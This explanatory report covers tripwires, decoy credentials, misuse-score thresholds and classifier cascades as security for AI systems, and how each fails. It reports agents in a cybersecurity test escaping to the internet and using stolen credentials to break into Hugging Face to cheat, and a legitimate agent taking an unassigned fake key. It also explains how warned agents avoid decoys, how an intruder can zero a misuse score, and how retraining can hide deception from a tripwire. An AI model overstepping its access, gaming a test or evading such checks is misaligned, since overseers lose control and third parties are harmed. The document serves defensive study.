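# Tripwires, sensor thresholds and tamper resistance as security for AI systems, and how they fail

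## What the measures protect and against whom

Operators of AI systems use tripwires, sensor thresholds and tamper resistance to try to detect or block misuse, theft and interference. A tripwire sets off a preset response when a specified event occurs, such as the use of a planted password. A threshold is the score or sensor reading above which an alarm goes off. Tamper resistance makes it difficult or expensive to interfere with a device or a trained model. Burglar alarms, card-fraud scores and bank safes work on the same principles. A complication with AI systems is that much of the evidence about what a system is doing comes from the system itself.

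### What there is to protect

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as the billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent what a model knows. A leading model's weights fill terabytes. In its study of how to secure weights, RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that once somebody has the file, running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Prices have changed since 2024, but a thief still avoids nearly all of the expense. Weights are also easier to guard than the ideas behind them because they form a single digital object, whereas RAND's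 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes research insights as scattered across code, documents and people's heads.

It is hard to know how often thieves succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a top model, arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. In October 2026, attackers broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, and reached "incomplete model weights" belonging to a limited number of its customers, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. The short public list offers little reassurance, because RAND reports that most intrusions by the most capable groups go undiscovered for years.

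The computation needs protection too. While the model runs, customers' text should stay private, and the model should be the one the customer was promised, unaltered. The model runs on accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which are chips built to do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Thieves also want the chips themselves, and Business Today's *Nvidia branded trailers stolen in California, thieves discover 20 tons of sand* notes that AI hardware is a growing target of cargo theft in the United States. The server must copy the weights into the accelerator's memory before the model can answer anything, so encrypting the disk protects the weights only until the server loads them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, points out that transfers between the main processor and the GPU are unencrypted in production systems.

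Keys are secret numbers or strings with several uses. Software uses an encryption key to make a file unreadable and to make it readable again. A device uses a private signing key to sign messages. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. An API key works like a long password that a customer's software uses to identify itself to a service. Anyone who copies a key can do what its owner can do with it, and the owner may not notice because they still have the original.

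A hash, by contrast, does not need to be secret. It is a short number that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one digit of the file changes the hash, and for a sound procedure nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An inspector can thus check terabytes of weights against a reference value of 64 characters. The hash does not show who computed it, so a device that reports a hash also has to sign it.

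Last comes the service itself. The operator wants it to stay up, to refuse dangerous requests, and to bill the right people.

### Adversaries by what they can touch

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, and sorted attackers by resources into five levels, the highest being well-funded state operations. These levels help a company decide how much security to buy. When judging a particular sensor or seal, an attacker's access matters more than their resources, because it determines which devices they might set off and which they can disable.

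A customer who can only send text and read the output has the least access, but can still do harm. CBS News reported that Anthropic had found people using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and had banned the accounts. Anthropic could see this because the models run on a closed system that it oversees. Customers can also attack the model itself. RAND's list includes extraction and distillation, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct or imitate it.

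A thief with stolen credentials has whatever access those credentials carry. With a customer's API key, the thief can use the service as that customer and at the customer's expense, a practice security firms call LLMjacking. The security company Symantec put a fake, unprotected AI service on the internet and logged more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Most were scouting, attempts with stolen API keys, or probes for exposed configuration files. One key often leads to another. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reports that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, which led eventually to a tampered extension that Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours.

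Insiders already have access, so they don't need to steal credentials. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats employees and contractors with privileged access as one of the main threats to models a company uses in-house. An insider may also know where the decoys are and what score sets off an alarm.

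The owner of the machine is a potential adversary, because a developer may rent servers from a cloud company or install its model on a client's premises. The owner then controls the power, the network and the room, and has no time limit. Someone with physical access can attach equipment that reads the traffic between processor and GPU. The main defence is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a TEE keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them, even if the operating system is compromised. But according to *CloakLM*, the encryption slows the system down, and the protected zone has to cover every component that handles the weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the copy on their own machine, without the developer's monitoring.

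A supplier has access to equipment before it is installed, perhaps years before. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes attackers who alter chips, cables, cooling or power equipment at that stage. An operator who calibrates sensors on already altered equipment will record the alteration as normal.

The newest adversary is an AI agent acting outside its authorisation. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and it starts out inside the system with access that the operator gave it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. During a cybersecurity test, they reached the open internet and looked for material to help them cheat. OpenAI reported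 that in one case they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws. They also used exposed login credentials to enter four accounts elsewhere, according to Fortune (2026). An adversary can evidently move from one kind of access to another within a single incident, and a defence that assumes a fixed set of intruders will miss this.

Practitioners take the last few cases seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It ranked confidential computing (the use of TEEs and related techniques) fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Modelling how an AI system might attack its host infrastructure ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. These rankings are informed opinion, and four of the paper's authors disclosed ties to companies that could profit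 from some of the recommendations.

### From sensor to response

Security measures do four jobs. Prevention stops an act, as encryption and locks do. Detection alerts someone during the act or soon after. Evidence lets an investigator establish later what happened. Response limits the damage, for instance by cancelling a key or shutting down a machine. A measure may do one of these well and the others not at all. For example, a paper seal on a server case may provide good evidence of tampering, though it doesn't prevent tampering or alert anyone to it.

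The Fireworks breach shows that a company can detect an intrusion and still lack evidence of what the intruders reached. The company detected misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October 2026, and its first bulletin accurately reported that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. A month later, after outside investigators had examined its systems, the company reported that the intruders had reached both, as TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* recounts.

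Any measure that detects and responds is a chain of four links. A sensor registers something, a decision rule determines whether it counts as an alarm, an alarm channel carries the alarm to a person or device that can act, and the response follows. If the links fail independently, the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances for each link:

P(chain works) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

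If four links fail independently and each works 95% of the time, the whole chain works about 81% of the time. The chain fails every time if any one link does. Independence is a generous assumption because an adversary who controls the machine can break several links with one act, even if chance failures are independent.

The delays at the four links also add up, and their total has to be shorter than the time the adversary needs. In the Fireworks affair, Uber's alerting failed and its response came too late. On 7 October, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud store that Uber had set up for Fireworks' work. According to Uber's filing, as quoted by ITPro, the store had alerting enabled, but "no alerts were triggered" because the credentials and the data flows were valid. The store therefore had some kind of sensor, but its decision rule treated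 anyone with a valid credential as a legitimate user. Uber learned of the theft from Fireworks two days later and cut the connections the same day, according to David's timeline, but the attacker had already taken the data of at least 16,236 drivers.

Delays later in the chain are harder for outsiders to locate. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) relays the claim in its title, which concerns the July intrusion. If the claim is right, OpenAI may have needed the ten days to recognise what its agents had done, which would be a fault in the decision rule, or it may have known sooner and been slow to pass the alarm on. Hugging Face had already detected the activity itself and begun containment before OpenAI's staff got in touch.

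A slow response to an alarm can also be expensive. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators at Google's security firm Mandiant saw fraudulent charges for stolen model access exceed $100,000 in a day, and reach $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. An alarm that sits unread in an inbox over a weekend would do little to limit losses at that rate.

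### A running example: the sealed server

Suppose a developer runs a language model for paying customers on a sealed server in another company's data centre. The developer operates the service, and the other company owns the server. Four measures protect the server. Its disk holds a decoy credential for an outside service, a login that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) gives every conversation a misuse score. The case contains tamper sensors. A chip on the board produces a signed report of the software the server has loaded, and the developer checks this report remotely before releasing the key to the model's weights.

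| Measure | Sensor | Decision rule | Alarm channel | Response | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy credential | The outside login service | Any use at all | Message to the developer's security staff | Cut the server off from the network | Thief with stolen credentials; insider; AI agent |
| Misuse score | Classifier on the server | Score above the threshold | Queue for a human reviewer | Block the reply or suspend the account | Customer who sends only text |
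| Tamper sensors | Switches and meters in the case | Reading outside the normal range | Wire to the chip that holds the keys | Erase the keys | Owner of the machine |
| Signed report | Chip that hashes the software | Hash differs from the expected value | Network connection to the developer | Withhold the key to the weights | Owner or insider who has changed the software |

Some of the measures apply to more than one kind of attacker. The misuse score covers a thief who uses a stolen API key to ask for forbidden help as well as ordinary customers, and the tamper sensors cover a visitor who tries to open the hardware as well as its owner. None of the four measures protects well against the supplier. The signed report would expose software that a supplier had altered, provided the developer knows the correct hash, but it would not reliably expose an altered chip, because the chip computes and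 signs the hash.

The four chains also differ in how much of each runs on the server. A program on the server produces the misuse score, so an intruder who takes over the server's main software can make every conversation score zero. That takeover alone does not let the intruder silence the login service that watches for the decoy, because that service runs on someone else's computer.

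## Tripwires: forbidden events and decoys

The decoy credential on the sealed server is a tripwire. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how people might control machines far more intelligent than themselves. In his version, as Grace (2014) summarises it in *Superintelligence 13*, developers test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. They can test its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its thinking. They might also set up a honeypot, a tempting opportunity that leads a badly behaved AI to reveal itself.

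*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides tripwires into technical and semantic ones. A technical tripwire responds to how the system runs, whatever algorithm it uses. It might fire when the system modifies its own code, or when code runs somewhere it shouldn't. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the system's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. Building a semantic tripwire requires detailed knowledge of the system's algorithms and data structures.

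The decoy credential is a technical tripwire. The login service records any use of it, and the alarm goes off without anyone having to work out why it was used. A semantic tripwire for a language model is harder to make this clear-cut. A program that looks for plans to deceive has to tell them apart from the plot of a spy novel, and no single event separates the two. In practice the program produces a score, so many semantic tripwires are thresholds. The term "tripwire" is commonly used both for thresholds and for alarms triggered by a single event. LessWrong's *Tripwire*, for instance, defines it as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts the AI down automatically.

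### What a good tripwire needs

An alarm is informative only if harmless activity rarely triggers it, so the best event for a tripwire is one with no legitimate cause, such as a login with the server's decoy credential. Reading the file that contains the credential is a worse choice, because backup programs and virus scanners read every file on a disk. In the Uber theft, the thief used valid credentials, so the alerting had nothing suspicious to detect. A decoy record among the licence data could have provided a suspicious event if the thief had a reason to access it and Fireworks' own software did not.

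The tripwire also has to lie on the routes that attackers take. A thief who searches the server's disk for passwords may well try the decoy. An intruder who only wants the weights can copy that file and leave, and the owner of the machine can attach equipment to the link between processor and GPU without reading the disk. A customer who only sends text never touches the decoy. The developer can add more tripwires, but each covers only one more route. For example, if the server has no reason to contact any address outside a short list, a device on the network can raise an alarm at any other connection.

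An intruder who knows where the decoys are can avoid them. The employee who planted a decoy credential knows not to use it, so this tripwire is weak against the insiders best placed to do damage. Outsiders can sometimes recognise a decoy from its design. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Rouxii, an AI program for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Given a list of clues, Rouxii identified publicly available honeypot software in 97% of cases, against 19% without the clues. Anyone can study the designs of those honeypots. A plausibly named credential for a service that the server might really use should be harder to spot, though these figures don't show how much harder.

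The alarm has to travel by a path the intruder can't reach. The outside login service meets this condition, and it records the attempt before the intruder learns whether the password works.

Finally, the developer has to decide on the response beforehand. In the running example, the response is to cut the server off from the network. The developer doesn't own the server or the network switch, so it needs either an agreement with the data centre or a measure it can take alone, such as cancelling every other credential stored on the server. Cutting the connection also ends the service for every paying customer. A staff member who gets the message at three in the morning will hesitate to do that in response to one login unless they have already been authorised. A narrower response, such as suspending one account for fifteen minutes, is easier to approve because a false alarm then causes less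 disruption.

### Decoys for AI-driven intruders

A decoy is a planted file, key, address or tool with no legitimate use. Security staff call decoy data a honeytoken or canary token, and a decoy machine or service a honeypot. Decoys have caught human intruders for decades because people who break into an unfamiliar system look around. AI agents may search differently, so researchers have begun to test whether agents touch decoys, whether decoys slow them down, and what decoys add to ordinary security.

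Agents do follow decoys. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) gave an AI penetration tester access to a file server with many ordinary directories and one enticingly named directory that contained 250 more, nested inside each other. In 20 trials, the agent consistently followed them to the bottom. Agents also often followed a planted link even when its address identified it as a trap. The researchers attribute this partly to training data full of textbook examples, in which an exposed administrator password can usually be exploited.

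In other experiments, decoys worked less well as detectors. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) built 11 websites, each with a security flaw that led to a secret string called a flag. Six models attempted the sites in 605 trials without any trap. The researchers then ran 3,061 trials with the stronger models on a subset of the sites, adding one misleading item at a time, such as a link to a fake administrator page or a note about an irrelevant file, without warning the agents. The three models that the researchers ran on their own machines requested a decoy at least once in 39% to 57% of their trials with a trap.

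If those requests had been the only alarm, it would have missed roughly half of the runs. More decoys should help. If each has a chance p of catching the intruder and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n decoys does so is:

P(at least one alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 39%, five decoys would catch about 92% of intruders if each worked independently. That independence is doubtful, because an agent that finds a working way in has no need to try anything else, and all five decoys then fail together. The websites were also exercises that the agents had been asked to solve, and a thief has more reason to be careful.

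Agents that touched a decoy did not always succeed less often. DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved the task in 87% of the runs in which it touched one and 85% of those in which it didn't. For GPT-OSS 120B the figures were 28% and 65%, and Golinelli and colleagues found that this model kept returning to the decoy pages. The decoys may not have caused the whole difference, because an agent that is already stuck is more likely to try a doubtful link. Decoys did slow the agents down. Those that touched one and still found the flag typically took about 20 more turns, and that delay may give the defender time to respond to the alarm before the intruder leaves.

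A decoy's location appears to matter a great deal. In *Optional Traps*, a laboratory study, the independent researcher Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock service that held protected records and leaked a real key on a debugging page. Decoys elsewhere on the service included an obsolete internal interface and a backup file with a fake key. A small model with 9.7 billion parameters read the leaked key and exported the records in six requests. It never touched a decoy because the real key already gave it the access it needed. This was a single session with each of two types of decoy, so it doesn't establish a rate.

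Ghifiardi then moved the decoy to where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with a smaller model, 20 under each of three conditions. This design separates the effect of fixing the leak from that of adding a decoy, which earlier studies had seldom done.

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
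|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak fixed | An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak fixed and decoy added | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All the measurable prevention came from fixing the leak. The decoy identified the attacker and removed its access, which the repair alone could not do. In the one session where the decoy did not catch the agent, the agent read the decoy page, tried another credential that the service didn't recognise, and ran out of turns. With only 20 sessions per condition, the true export rate under either defence could be as high as 16%. The instructions also told the agent where to look, so the 19 catches measure whether it would use a decoy it had found, not whether it would find one by itself.

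In a further test on Google Cloud, an attacker holding a valid key for the real service logged in to a decoy service, and within 303 milliseconds the real service was refusing the attacker's requests. A legitimate client on the same service completed all 100 of its requests. This was one observation under controlled conditions, with no other traffic. When Ghifiardi later set a group of five agents on the service, three used the fake key and lost access between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving the key, while the other two carried on. Because this response blocks only those who touch the decoy, legitimate users keep their access, but so does any accomplice who hasn't touched it.

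Some researchers want decoys to defeat an attack as well as detect it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues designed 15 techniques that plant misleading text in files, web pages and system messages. Some hide valuable material, some lure the attacking agent into revealing itself, and others trap it in pointless work. One kind of honeytoken contains characters that a person and a language model copy differently, so the defender can tell which of them used it. The researchers tested 249 pieces of text in 17 kinds of location against three attack agents, running each agent on four models from 2024. On average, the techniques worked 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. For misleading text, "worked" meant that the false information entered the agent's notes, which is much easier to achieve than triggering an alarm. Detection was an aim of only four of the 15 techniques.

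The paper's best-known result comes from 11 practice machines, on which one agent made three attempts without the defences and three with them. The agent failed every time against the defended machines, so the paper reports a 100% success rate for the defences. But on five of the machines, the agent never managed the final step to full control even without the defences, so the experiment could not show that they helped there. The result is more convincing for the easier machines, where the agent usually succeeded without them.

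Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that the defences worked 84% of the time against an unsuspecting agent but only 1% of the time against one whose instructions described them. The warned agent also rejected 94% of harmless material, which would make it nearly useless for attacks. A combination of several detectors gave the attacker a better balance, since it rejected 25% of harmless material and missed 14% of the traps. By the formula above, an agent using these detectors that met ten such traps would fall for at least one 78% of the time, again assuming independence. These tests used GPT-4o, and a newer model may be able to detect decoys without rejecting so much harmless material.

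The warned agent's caution suggests that decoys can be useful even if nobody touches them. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI recommended decoys to defenders at the Black Hat security conference, according to a newsletter from Tracebit, a company with a commercial interest in them. OpenAI argued that an agent has to slow down if it is unsure whether a credential will raise an alarm. For this purpose, the operator would want attackers to know that decoys exist but not where they are. The newsletter doesn't include a measurement of the delay.

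Decoys have caught very few AI agents outside the laboratory. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses. The servers' messages contained instructions that a language model might obey but an ordinary attack program would ignore. The researchers also timed the replies to rule out people who played along, because their own test agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds. In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, of which eight seemed to involve an AI agent. One of the sessions they describe had gaps of more than ten seconds between commands, which suggests a person was typing.

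By December 2025 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential AI agents, three of which had passed both tests. These numbers are a poor guide to how common AI attackers were. The servers covered a tiny part of the internet, the data end before 2026, and the method counts only agents that obey the planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, so such a count could stay low while the real number rises.

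Pasquini and colleagues also tried a decoy that asks for something a real service might plausibly require. Before it releases its fake keys, it may demand a written record of the change the agent intends to make. The wording of that record helps identify the model. On average they picked the right one of 15 candidate models about 90% of the time, and in a separate experiment they identified the right one of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in 92% of runs. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names but still wrote in a recognisable way. An investigator could use this evidence to connect several attacks, though it doesn't identify the person behind them, and many people use the same model.

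### A tripwire in an agent toolkit

Software developers also use the word "tripwire" for more routine checks. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, lets developers attach checks called guardrails. An input guardrail examines the user's request, and an output guardrail examines the agent's final answer. Each returns a value indicating whether its tripwire was triggered. If it was, the toolkit raises an error and stops the run. A company might use an input guardrail to prevent its customer-service agent from doing users' homework.

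By default, an input guardrail runs at the same time as the agent. This saves the user from waiting, but according to OpenAI's documentation, the agent may already have used its tools by the time a failed check stops it. If the check takes two seconds and the agent sends an email after one, the tripwire fires correctly but too late to stop the email. An output guardrail can't prevent this either, because it runs after the agent has finished.

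The developer can set the toolkit to complete the input check before the agent starts, which slows the reply. The toolkit also offers guardrails around individual tools, which can block a call before it runs. For an agent that only writes text, a check that runs alongside it may be good enough. If an agent can delete files or move money, the check has to finish first. Even then, a guardrail that uses another model to judge whether a request looks acceptable is a semantic tripwire, and it will sometimes be wrong.

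### How tripwires fail

The simplest failure is that the intruder never triggers the tripwire, as in the session where the agent found a real key first. Nobody notices, because a month without an alarm looks the same whether the server is secure or the intruder has avoided the decoy. Suppose the developer believes there is a 10% chance that an AI-driven intruder got in this month, and that the decoy would catch 39% of such intruders. If the decoy never raises false alarms, a month without an alarm lowers the estimate only to about 6%. If the suspected intruder is an insider who knows where the decoy is, the lack of an alarm shouldn't change the estimate at all.

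Harmless agents also touch decoys. In one of the group trials, Ghifiardi included a legitimate agent whose instructions contained the correct key. It read the debugging page anyway, chose the fake key it found there over its own, and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. These are single trials with small models, so they are not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. But the first trial undermines the assumption that legitimate users never touch a decoy, because the agent was trying to do its job when it took a credential that nobody had assigned to it. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating a touched decoy as a strong but inconclusive signal and choosing a response that is easy to reverse.

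Such an alarm correctly detects what the agent did, though it may suggest the wrong motive, so it isn't quite a false alarm. OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts during the July incident, and their operator would surely have wanted to know about the first one. If the developer in the running example lets an AI agent maintain the server, the developer should expect the agent to set off some alarms and should prepare a milder response to them than to a thief's.

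Staff may also ignore a genuine alarm. Real intrusions are rare, so even occasional false alarms can outnumber the correct ones, and staff learn that an alarm usually means nothing. A severe response makes this worse. If every alarm disconnects all the customers, staff have a strong incentive to find an innocent explanation before they act, and somebody will eventually propose switching the tripwire off. False alarms are easier to fix with a decoy than with a graded score, because the operator can usually find out who or what used the decoy and remove the cause. For example, if a backup program repeatedly sets off the alarm, the operator can move the decoy to a better place.

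A tripwire becomes less informative when developers respond to an alarm by changing the AI until the alarm stops. Grace quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects that when AI systems make bad decisions, people will change the algorithms. That is sensible if the change removes the cause. But suppose a semantic tripwire fires on a model's plans to deceive its developers, and they retrain the model until the tripwire stops firing. They may have removed the tendency to deceive, or they may equally have produced a model that deceives them in a form the tripwire doesn't recognise. The absence of an alarm was some evidence of safety before the retraining, but it is much weaker evidence afterwards, because the developers would have kept retraining until the alarm stopped whether or not the model was still deceptive. They can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of the retraining and using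 them only to check the result, but if they also retrain after each failure on those tests, the tests lose their value too.

Even a tripwire that works perfectly may only postpone the danger. In her notes on Bostrom's chapter, Grace worries that boxing (keeping an AI isolated), limiting its abilities, and tripwires only stall a superintelligence and don't give anyone a safe way to use it. Somebody less careful could then build an unrestricted system that overtakes the controlled one. She compares these methods to slowing down AI research, which gives people time to look for a better solution but doesn't provide one. She also considers that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its owners' goals, or might help people reach a more stable situation.

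The objection is much weaker for the dangers that operators face now. A decoy that delays a thief for an hour may stop the thief from copying the weights, and the login record gives investigators a place to start. A developer who catches an AI agent using a stray credential can examine what led to it while the damage is still small. The value of delaying a superintelligence depends on what people do with the time, and a company gains very little if it restarts the same system the next morning.

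### Capability tripwires

Companies and governments also use "tripwire" for a level of AI ability that they say in advance will trigger stronger safeguards. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed several, including the ability to give a non-expert the advice needed to produce and release a chemical or biological weapon. Bostrom's tests of ability are an early version of the idea.

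A capability tripwire has little in common with the decoy on the server, except that both set a limit in advance. The decoy fires when somebody does something, whereas a capability tripwire fires when testers conclude that a model could do something. Testers may disagree about the result or fail to draw out everything the model can do. The login service can pass its alarm to a program that cuts the connection within a second, but the company's leaders have to carry out the response to a capability tripwire by delaying a product or paying for new safeguards. The company that decides whether the limit has been crossed also bears the cost if it has.

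OpenAI faced such a decision in 2026. In August it said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, and it restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to be designated Critical for cybersecurity. Two days later OpenAI began to release it to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Someone who expected the Critical level to prevent a release would say that the tripwire had failed, while OpenAI could reply that its safeguards were the response.

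Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge before any model had triggered it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same test result could therefore lead to a pause one year but not the next, depending on how quickly a rival was catching up.

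## Alarm thresholds on misuse scores

The developer of the sealed server also has to decide how high a misuse score must be to trigger an alarm. A decoy doesn't require this decision, because someone either uses the fake password or doesn't. A classifier gives every conversation a score, and a harmless question about chemistry can score higher than well-disguised misuse. The developer faces the same problem with thresholds on electrical current and the tamper sensors in the server's case.

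### Two kinds of error

A misuse score is meant to be higher for more suspicious cases, and any score above the threshold raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of real misuse that raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so the developer can reduce false alarms only at the risk of missing more misuse. A classifier could catch all misuse by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

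The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Researchers often summarise it by the area beneath it, the AUROC. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen case of misuse scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing classifiers because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but an operator must still choose a threshold to run an alarm.

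The usual rule starts from the false-alarm rate that the operator can tolerate, written α. The operator scores a collection of harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile, the value that a share α of those scores exceeds:

threshold = (1 − α) quantile of the scores on harmless data

With 10,000 harmless conversations and a target false-alarm rate α of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. The operator needs no examples of misuse to set it, which helps because real examples are scarce. But this rule sets only the false-alarm rate, so the operator has to measure the detection rate separately.

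An operator can instead assign a weight to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) does this for Google DeepMind's detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. It gives false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity 2. The weight on ordinary traffic is high because real attacks are rare.

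### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the developer's service handles ten million conversations, of which 100 are misuse. The base rate, the share of all cases that are misuse, is one in 100,000. The classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It catches 95 of the 100 cases of misuse, but it also raises about 10,000 false alarms on the other 9,999,900 conversations. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 95 out of about 10,095, or 0.9%.

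In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When misuse is rare, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d, as Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small computer network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only about two thirds of its alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be correct. People tend to overlook how rare intrusions are when they judge a detector, which is the base-rate fallacy in the title.

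The developer has three ways to improve the result, and they differ greatly in effect:

| Classifier | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Detection raised to 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Second stage added to the original classifier | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The second stage in the last row is a more careful check of only the flagged conversations. It keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. This arrangement, called a cascade, makes a resource-intensive check practical because the check runs on only about one conversation in a thousand.

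The 47% precision holds only if the two stages make mistakes independently. A toxicologist's question that looks like a request for a poison may well mislead both. If such shared mistakes lead the second stage to keep half of the false alarms instead of 1%, precision falls to about 1.8%, and the second stage helps very little.

### Classifiers and probes in service

Anthropic has published detailed results for two generations of classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the older system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language, used a language model to generate training examples from the list, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One classifier reads the user's request. The other reads the reply as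 the model writes it, updates its score with every token, and stops the reply if the score passes the threshold.

In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), the model with classifiers refused over 95% of attempts, against 14% without them. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and cost 23.7% more to run. An earlier prototype, which refused considerably more, had withstood over 3,000 hours of attack by invited testers. In one apparent success against the prototype, although the classifier flagged the reply, the service could still send up to 128 more tokens.

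The newer system uses an activation probe to check for misuse with much less computation. A language model produces many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it computes each token. A simple probe multiplies these by weights learned from examples and adds up the results to give a score. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

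The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The probe can be allowed to raise many false alarms because an alarm sends the exchange to the classifier instead of triggering a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. A probe and a classifier therefore work better together in a cascade than two classifiers do, though their scores are still noticeably correlated.

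The researchers set each classifier's threshold by the quantile rule so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then ran the finished cascade in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it flagged 0.05% of queries. Nobody reports how many of those queries were misuse, but if misuse is rare, nearly all of them were false alarms. The paper compares the 0.05% with the older system's published 0.38%, although the researchers' own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the cascade added only 3.5% as much as that rebuilt version.

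Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the cascade and found one serious vulnerability. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. The improvement is encouraging but uncertain, because at the old rate 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

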